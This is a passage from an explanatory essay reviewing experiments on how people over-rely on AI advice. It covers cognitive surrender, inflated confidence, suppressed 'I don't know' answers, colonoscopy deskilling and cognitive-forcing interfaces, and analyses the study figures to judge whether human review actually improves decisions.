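Comparing the two orders is a better test of anchoring than measuring how often people follow wrong advice. In the model, the final odds are a product, so the order of multiplication doesn't change them. A rational person with the same file and the same AI answer should therefore reach the same conclusion whichever they see first. The house-price experiment found no clear sign of anchoring on this test, but order did affect the radiologists.

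If the order affects people's answers, that alone doesn't show which group made the mistake. People who see the AI's answer first may give it too much weight or read the file less carefully, while people who judge first may give too much weight to their own opinion. Changing the order also wouldn't help people who have been misinformed about the AI's accuracy. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study might have gained more from being told the AI's true accuracy than from having another 15 seconds to decide.

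## Confidence and the willingness to say "I don't know"

An official who feels sure about a file has little reason to check the evidence again, ask a colleague or decline to decide. Human oversight therefore works best if people feel less confident in the cases they are likely to get wrong. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says a lack of confidence is one of the things that make people stop and think.

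AI advice can raise people's confidence even when it leaves something out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and offered advice in the form of ChatGPT plans with a key step removed. In one experiment that assigned the advice at random, receiving it made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. People who chose to use the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

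Many people don't look for gaps. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that most people who used ChatGPT for hard reasoning tasks asked it only once per question. They often pasted in the question and accepted the answer.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

The three preregistered experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with 1,372 participants in all, measured accuracy and confidence. Participants solved seven problems in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think it costs 10.

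Some participants could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot got 45.8 percent right. Those with it got 71.0 percent right when its answers were right and 31.5 percent when they were wrong. The 25-point gain and 15-point loss in the earlier break-even example come from these figures.

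The effect on people who asked was larger, because participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of the problems. When they asked and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80 percent of the time, so they were right at most 20 percent. On the problems where they didn't ask, they must have been right about 44 percent of the time. People without the chatbot did about as well, so those who asked were probably not much worse at the puzzles to begin with.

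Participants with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77 percent, 12 points higher than the 65 percent for those without it. If the chatbot was right half of the time, their accuracy was about 51 percent, 5 points higher than without it. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

One overall rating can't show how confident people were in each answer, so participants in the third experiment rated every answer separately. Their average confidence was 82 percent when the chatbot was available and 78 percent when it wasn't. It was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, an answer rated 10 points higher had 22 percent better odds of being right.

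This extra confidence may outlast the advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a very confident AI still felt more confident after the AI was removed. Real-time feedback reduced but did not eliminate the effect.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

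In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, the deadline lowered accuracy from 47 to 33 percent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it lowered accuracy from 80 to 71 percent when the chatbot was right and from 20 to 12 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy gap between right and wrong advice was about 60 points with or without the deadline.

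People under time pressure did not consult the chatbot more often. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may explain part of the fall in accuracy. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other participants. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often (92 percent compared with 88). They became better at telling right advice from wrong, whereas many of the interface changes described earlier made people follow both more or both less.

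| Correct answers | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

However, wrong advice still lowered accuracy compared with working alone under the same conditions, by about 12 points without payment and feedback and by about 19 points with them. The difference between these drops could be due to chance, because each person solved only one problem without the chatbot, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the loss. They seem to have made people better at the puzzles in general, which also helped them spot wrong answers.

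Participants received both payment and feedback or neither, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

### Does "cognitive surrender" add anything to automation bias?

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Shaw and Nave propose AI as a third kind, "System 3". They define cognitive surrender as adopting AI's answers with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates a specific task but stays in charge, as when using a calculator. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender don't realise they have handed over the decision.

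Shaw and Nave consider automation bias narrower than surrender, because it concerns specific errors, whereas surrender is a general tendency to depend on AI. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already described automation bias as a replacement for careful information seeking, which overlaps with much of what Shaw and Nave call surrender. The two also have similar predictors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking or did better on a reasoning test were less vulnerable to the AI's wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more were more vulnerable.

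The experiments do not measure surrender separately from automation bias. Shaw and Nave recorded surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot, received a wrong answer and gave that answer, which Skitka would have called a commission error. This happened in 73 percent of the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

Such a count can't show whether people had stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the obvious one, and people without the chatbot got 54 percent of the problems wrong in the first experiment, so many participants may have reached the obvious answer themselves and then seen the chatbot give the same answer. Others may have read its explanation carefully and found it convincing. The count also leaves out anyone who copied a right answer without thinking, even though that fits the definition of surrender.

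The concept adds the prediction that someone who adopts an answer as their own should feel sure of it. The definition of automation bias doesn't specify how people feel afterwards. The results fit that prediction, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that people who believe a chatbot is usually right feel surer after consulting it. Researchers could try to distinguish the two explanations by asking people to justify their answers, since Shaw and Nave expect those who surrender to give shorter justifications.

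Nave told The Capitol Forum that surrender makes sense when the AI is right, because people then get more done and do it faster.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who all received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that their AI (Step 3.5 Flash) would nearly always get them wrong. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

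In Study 1a, people abstained on 36 percent of questions without AI and on 6 percent when they could ask the AI. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so in Study 1b the researchers showed answers they had recorded earlier. In that study, abstention fell from 44 percent to 3 percent.

The other three studies also tested payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. Study 3 reminded them of this rule at every question. Study 4 did the same, but showed the AI's answer automatically rather than on request.

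| Study | Payment | Abstained: without AI → with AI | Correct: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People with AI therefore gave wrong answers to questions that they would have got right alone, as well as guessing where they would otherwise have abstained. Two of the 18 recorded AI answers happened to include a detail that the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 11 percent. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7 and 11 percent.

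In Study 4, participants saw the AI's answer beside the question from the start, as in an AI-first workflow. Abstention fell about as much as in Study 3, where participants could request advice.

Payment made people more careful. They asked for the AI's answer less often (in Study 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3), and their accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 points in all three studies. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from a search engine. The abstention rate with AI never rose above 8 percent, even though wrong answers now cost money. Under the payment rule, the average paid participant in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it, compared with nothing for abstaining every time.

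In Study 2, average confidence without payment was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, although those with AI were right about a third as often. With payment, the averages were 38 and 74.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when the AI offers a fluent answer, people need less certainty before they are willing to respond. Given the confidence ratings, the threshold could also stay the same while the AI raises people's confidence above it. Someone who can win or lose 10 cents should answer whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Answering is therefore sensible for someone who is 74 percent sure, and their mistake is being overconfident.

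If that explanation is right, encouraging people to admit ignorance will do little, because they don't feel ignorant. Suppose an office tells its officials to refer a file to a colleague whenever they are less than half sure. An official with the average confidence of the unpaid participants without AI would refer the file, but one with the average confidence of the unpaid participants with AI would not, even though a second opinion would be most useful in that case.

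### What the participants had reason to expect

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in abstention can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what people know at the time, as Guo and colleagues and Collins argued about advice in general. Participants had little reason to expect that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong.

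People used to better models might reasonably have trusted this one. In July 2026, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed to identify the car a character drives in an Italian comedy but got most of the other questions right. With an AI like that, fewer abstentions would mostly mean more right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether abstention falls as far when the AI is usually right.

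Their experiments and Shaw and Nave's therefore show how people respond to a wrong answer when nothing warns them about it. The experiments don't estimate how much harm AI does in everyday use. In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw called the puzzle experiments a clean demonstration rather than a complete map of AI use.

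In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become more careful with a bad AI once they see it fail, as we would expect if they trusted it only because they had no reason to doubt it. Students answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The instructions warned that the model might not always be correct.

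The largest of these experiments, with 420 students, ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. On this question, the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to that answer after a conversation, depending on what the AI had done on the four earlier questions and whether the students had learned the correct answers to them.

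| | AI right on all four earlier questions | AI wrong on all four earlier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much warier of the AI that had misled them. Without that feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how wary students were. This partly supports the objection to the film experiments, because people adjust when they get evidence of errors. It also suggests that they rarely find that evidence themselves, even when they feel sure of their own answers.

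Feedback helped less when students were unsure. In another experiment, the last question was one students had answered with little confidence, and 61 percent adopted the AI's answer even after learning that the AI had been wrong four times out of four. Across all groups in that experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21 to 76 percent after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent.

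Shaw advised Dolan's readers to protect their critical thinking by forming their own answers first and then using AI to challenge them. Neither the puzzle nor the film experiments tested that order. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, all the students answered before seeing the AI's advice, so there was no comparison to show whether judging first helped. It was clearly not enough on its own, since over a third of those who had a conversation and no feedback abandoned a right answer that they had been almost certain of. A one-line hint with no argument persuaded 17 percent of students overall, compared with 42 percent for a conversation, so people may be more likely to keep a first answer when AI gives only a rating than when a chatbot argues with them.

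Many officials get much less feedback than these students did. A prison official who confirms a low risk rating may wait years to find out whether the inmate reoffends. If a high rating keeps the inmate in prison, nobody finds out whether it was wrong.

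## Attention and skill when advice is usually right

In many of the experiments described so far, the AI was wrong in at least a quarter of cases. Few institutions would knowingly buy a system with that error rate. A more accurate AI leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch, but it also gives them less reason to check its advice.

Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes and finds 80 percent of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in one case out of 10, the reviewer finds an error about every two hours. If it is wrong in one case out of 100, the reviewer finds one about every 21 hours. The rest of the time, the reviewer only confirms the AI's answers, so checking starts to feel wasteful and the reviewer begins to skim. Skimming rarely has visible consequences. If nobody tells the reviewer about missed errors, the AI seems more reliable than it is, which gives the reviewer a reason to check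 even less. By the time the AI makes a serious mistake, the reviewer may barely be reading the files.

### How much a reviewer adds to a very accurate AI

An AI that is 99 percent accurate gets 10 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of its errors corrects three of them and leaves seven, so accuracy rises from 99 to 99.3 percent.

But reviewers also overrule correct answers. If this reviewer overrules one in every 100 correct answers, that adds 9.9 errors, for a total of 16.9. The institution would have made fewer errors without a reviewer.

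| AI errors caught | Right answers overruled | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | No reviewer | 10 |
| 30% | None | 7 |
| 30% | 1 in 330 | 10 |
| 30% | 1 in 100 | 16.9 |
| 80% | 1 in 100 | 11.9 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 9.9 |

Suppose AI advice is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches every error but wrongly overrides 1 in 100 correct answers will barely improve accuracy. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may not help. If it raises the share of errors they catch from 30 to 50 percent, they correct two more cases per 1,000, but two extra false overrides would cancel that gain.

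This count treats all errors as equally bad. In the example with 16.9 errors, the review is still worthwhile if correcting one of the AI's errors prevents more than 3.3 times the harm that a false override causes.

### Complacency, from control rooms to recruiters

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, and operators who no longer do the task lose the skill they need to take over.

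Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed a form of complacency in which an operator with several tasks looks less at the one that the machine seems to handle well. This can be sensible, since watching a reliable machine takes time from other work. A missed error therefore does not prove complacency, because someone who divided their attention perfectly would also miss a few.

Pearson and colleagues give an example from fingerprint examination. Software searches a database and ranks the possible matches, and examiners come to expect the true match at the top. Earlier studies found that examiners declared more false matches near the top of the list and missed more true matches further down.

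Their own experiment with real and synthetic faces provides less evidence about complacency, because the guidance was wrong half of the time. People with AI guidance judged about 76 percent of faces correctly when the guidance was right and 55 percent when it was wrong. In an earlier study, people without guidance judged 67 percent correctly. If those rates held for an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, guidance would raise accuracy by about 8 points. The rates might not hold, though, because people might look less closely if the guidance were nearly always right.

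Like the shoppers who read AI summaries, participants misjudged how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces.

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a formal model of the trade-off between AI quality and human effort. In the model, people gain less from paying attention as the AI improves, so they try less hard, and a very good AI can lead to worse decisions than a mediocre one. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave AI recommendations to a random subset of the recruiters. They judged applicants' maths ability, and their judgements could be compared with real scores because the data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*).

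According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the weaker one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve over time. Recruiters with the weaker AI stayed more alert and got better at the task.

A better AI makes the final decisions worse only if the reviewer's attention falls a long way. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and the reviewer corrects 60 percent of its errors, four errors remain per 100 cases. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, more than four remain only if the reviewer corrects fewer than 20 percent of its errors. With one that is right 97 percent of the time, three remain even if the reviewer corrects none. Dell'Acqua's result is therefore more likely with a moderately accurate AI than with an excellent one.

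### Repeating the AI's errors without the AI

An AI's influence can last after people stop using it, so the problem may not be only temporary inattention. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) ran three experiments with a simulated diagnostic task and found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they worked alone.

In the 2026 study mentioned earlier, Vicente and Matute also tested whether warnings could prevent this. Participants judged whether each picture of tissue had more dark or light cells. For the first 60 pictures, most groups saw an AI's recommendation, which was right on 50 and wrong on all ten pictures with one particular mixture, such as 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light. Participants then classified 25 pictures without the AI, including five with that mixture.

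The table shows how often people misclassified the mixture that the AI got wrong. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two similar groups.

| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1: told that 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
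| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: warned that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: same warning as in Experiment 2 | 32% | 15% |
| 3: warned, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In Experiment 3, people who had used the AI without a warning had an error rate of 24 percent afterwards, compared with 6 percent for people who had never used it. The task was easy, so they seem to have learned a mistake from the AI that they would rarely have made alone.

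Reliance also grew during the task. In Experiment 1, people who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy made significantly more errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, while errors stayed steady among those told about the 20 percent error rate. This fits the idea that people check less over time. But the AI always made the same mistake, so they may instead have come to believe that it was right about that mixture. The uninformed group still estimated that 22 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, more than the true 17 percent.

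The evidence that warnings work is mixed. The general warning clearly reduced errors in Experiment 2 but made almost no difference in Experiment 3 while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that it still reduced the lasting effect, because the unwarned group's later errors differed significantly from those of people who had never used the AI, while the warned group's did not. Comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly is a better test, and the difference between them (15 percent compared with 24) was not significant. In Experiment 1, stating the error rate rather than the accuracy rate also made no significant difference.

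In Experiment 1, warning people with information about the AI's accuracy did not seem to make them reject its correct recommendations. On a harder task, where people can't easily see which recommendations are wrong, a warning might lead them to reject more of the correct ones.

All of this happened within about 15 minutes, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. The effect also depends on the AI repeating the same kind of error, since people can't learn a pattern from random mistakes. Something similar may happen at work. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024) in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

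### Colonoscopy without the AI

Professionals might also lose skill from lack of practice, even if the AI teaches them nothing false. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

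*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was switched on for some days and off for others. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

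Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps, and another in which physicians became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI support.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors may explain the result. The study compares two periods, and AI was not the only change between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination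 took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37 percent of patients had a colonoscopy.

The colonoscopies with AI are another reason for caution. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier. Their skills may have declined so much that AI could not make up for it, the patients or the workload may have changed, or the gap may be due to chance. A comparison with similar centres that did not adopt AI in those months would have helped to separate these explanations.

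Endoscopists found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, in both periods, at about six per 100 colonoscopies. If they did miss more growths, they may have missed mostly the less serious ones.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among 13 endoscopists in Norway. The endoscopists did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after they stopped. The study measured skill by the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

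| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's gain with AI was statistically significant. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. However, the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a fall of about 5 percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced endoscopists also had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. The measure ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss any decline in finding them.

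The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI, but the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may reduce unaided performance only during periods when people still use it. If so, the Polish result may come more from a habit of waiting for the AI's marks, which people can drop, than from a loss of ability.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre over three years, also found no decline. After AI was introduced, endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster in colonoscopies done without it, and weaker ones did not get worse. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. The endoscopists could also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

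Some loss of skill might be acceptable. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere, as they did with calculators. They consider this unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is unavailable or misleading. But a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors needs those skills. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their Polish study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that researchers need rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

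### Keeping reviewers attentive and in practice

Airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see, then tell the screeners whether they caught them. An institution could add known AI errors to its reviewers' cases in the same way. Reviewers would see errors more often, and the institution could measure how many they catch. For example, if the AI is wrong in 1 percent of 1,000 real cases, adding 40 cases with known errors would raise the error rate to almost 5 percent and the workload by about 4 percent. If a reviewer caught 12 of the 40, the institution could estimate that the reviewer catches 30 percent of errors, give or take 14 percentage points.

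This method comes from airport security, and it could backfire with AI advice because reviewers who meet more errors may also overrule more right answers. In the earlier example, raising the catch rate from 30 to 70 percent would correct four more cases per 1,000, but raising false overrides from 1 to 1.5 per 100 would add five errors. The seeded errors would also have to resemble the AI's real ones, and the institution would have to remove them before anyone acted on them. Many experiments have planted wrong AI advice, but usually to measure reliance rather than to keep people alert.

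Research suggests that the effect of giving people feedback with AI advice depends on the feedback's content. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, feedback made students warier of an AI that had been wrong, but more willing to follow one that had been right. If an AI is usually right, full feedback would mostly confirm its advice and might make people less careful. Feedback about missed errors seems more promising. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) recommends that endoscopists report polyps that the AI misses, if this adds little to their work. Such reports can't include polyps that both the AI and the endoscopist missed.

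The case for limiting workload comes mainly from older research on complacency. A direct test would give reviewers the same AI and vary only how many cases they had to finish. AI can also reduce workload without reducing the number of patients. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44 percent and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. The trial compared two whole systems, so it can't show how attentive the readers were, but any loss of attention was not enough to cancel the benefit.

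Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In the same set of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-off sessions for trainees. Neither letter reports a test of these ideas, and the Polish study gives a reason to doubt that unaided work is enough. Its endoscopists did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI during the period when their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it, though deliberate practice with feedback might do better.

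Unaided performance is hard to audit. An audit needs about 820 unaided colonoscopies before AI and 820 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each in the three months before AI, so auditing one person to that standard would take almost ten years. A hospital could instead pool its endoscopists' results or test each of them on recorded examinations with known answers, although people who know they are being tested may look harder than usual.

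## Interface changes meant to make people check

An institution can also design the screen to make people check the AI's advice, so that checking depends less on their staying alert. The official might have to answer before seeing the AI's rating, read the AI's reasons, or look at an indicator of how reliable the AI is on this file. A good change would make people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.

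### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes a person think before they can see or accept the advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pause before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three such steps with AI advice.

They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements. It was wrong on a quarter of the meals, always because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. In different rounds, participants worked alone, saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, or went through one of these forcing steps:

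- **Answer first.** They made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** They saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask.** The suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues did not report the last row, but it follows from the other two.

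| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48 percent of the time with a forcing step and 64 percent without one. Even with forcing, they did much worse than they would have alone. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right.

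That 5-point loss could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raises average accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, forcing would lower it by almost 4 points.

The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence here that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

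Buçinca said in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, that participants disliked these steps. The ratings show this less clearly. People found the system more complex with a forcing step (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the drops in trust and in willingness to use it could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, but they may have been happier because they hadn't noticed the errors.

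Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without it. Other people improved from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. But both groups got much better at choosing the ingredient to remove.

### Later tests of forcing

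*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects. Recent experiments are less encouraging.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, then on 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. Half the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's classification.

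Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, people who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's advice first. Individual scores varied enough that the gap could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that judging first helped.

Participants who judged first stayed about as accurate in their first answers throughout, so they often had a right answer and gave it up, like the participants in the mock court cases. Their confidence in those first answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's stated accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable.

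The effect of a forcing step may also depend on which question people have to answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind one of the AI's steps, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

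People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts less often than those who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed". A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, reverses both the ranking of the two prompts and which tasks were hardest, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until someone resolves that, the experiment is weak evidence for either prompt.

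Some extra steps make people check less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that an installer could fit within a week. Two-thirds of the AI's answers broke one of the stated requirements. For half of the participants, the AI first asked two questions about their preferences. These participants felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including flawed ones. They were most likely to miss an error when it concerned something the AI had asked about. Answering questions takes effort, but people spend that effort thinking about their own wishes rather than checking the AI's answer.

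Forcing might interfere less with people's use of correct advice if it appeared only when they were likely to be careless. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forced pauses reduced overreliance and raised accuracy when the system imposed them at moments of high trust. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice did not reduce underreliance. In a workplace, the system would have to keep asking people how much they trust it or guess from their behaviour.

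### The cost of disagreeing

The confirm-and-modify screen that Agudo and colleagues studied makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of that extra work. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Half only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The other half also had to enter the right value for any figure they marked incorrect.

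People who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures, whether the figures were wrong or right. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

Beck and colleagues emphasise the increase in overreliance, but four of the seven figures they scored were wrong, far more than an institution would expect from a system it had bought. If the extra work did not lower accuracy even with that many errors, it would probably raise accuracy with an AI that is usually right, because it would protect more right answers from mistaken corrections. The extra work would still be a bad idea where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

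An institution could also make agreeing take as much work as disagreeing, for example by requiring the official to cite evidence from the file for either choice. Beck and colleagues did not test this.

Participants with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate. This is partly due to the design, since someone who rejected every figure would have been right 57 percent of the time, and someone who accepted every figure only 43 percent. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and neither did whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong.

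People caught 82 percent of figures with mistyped digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31 percent when spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. Making corrections easier to enter would do little for errors that people don't know enough to recognise.

### Explanations

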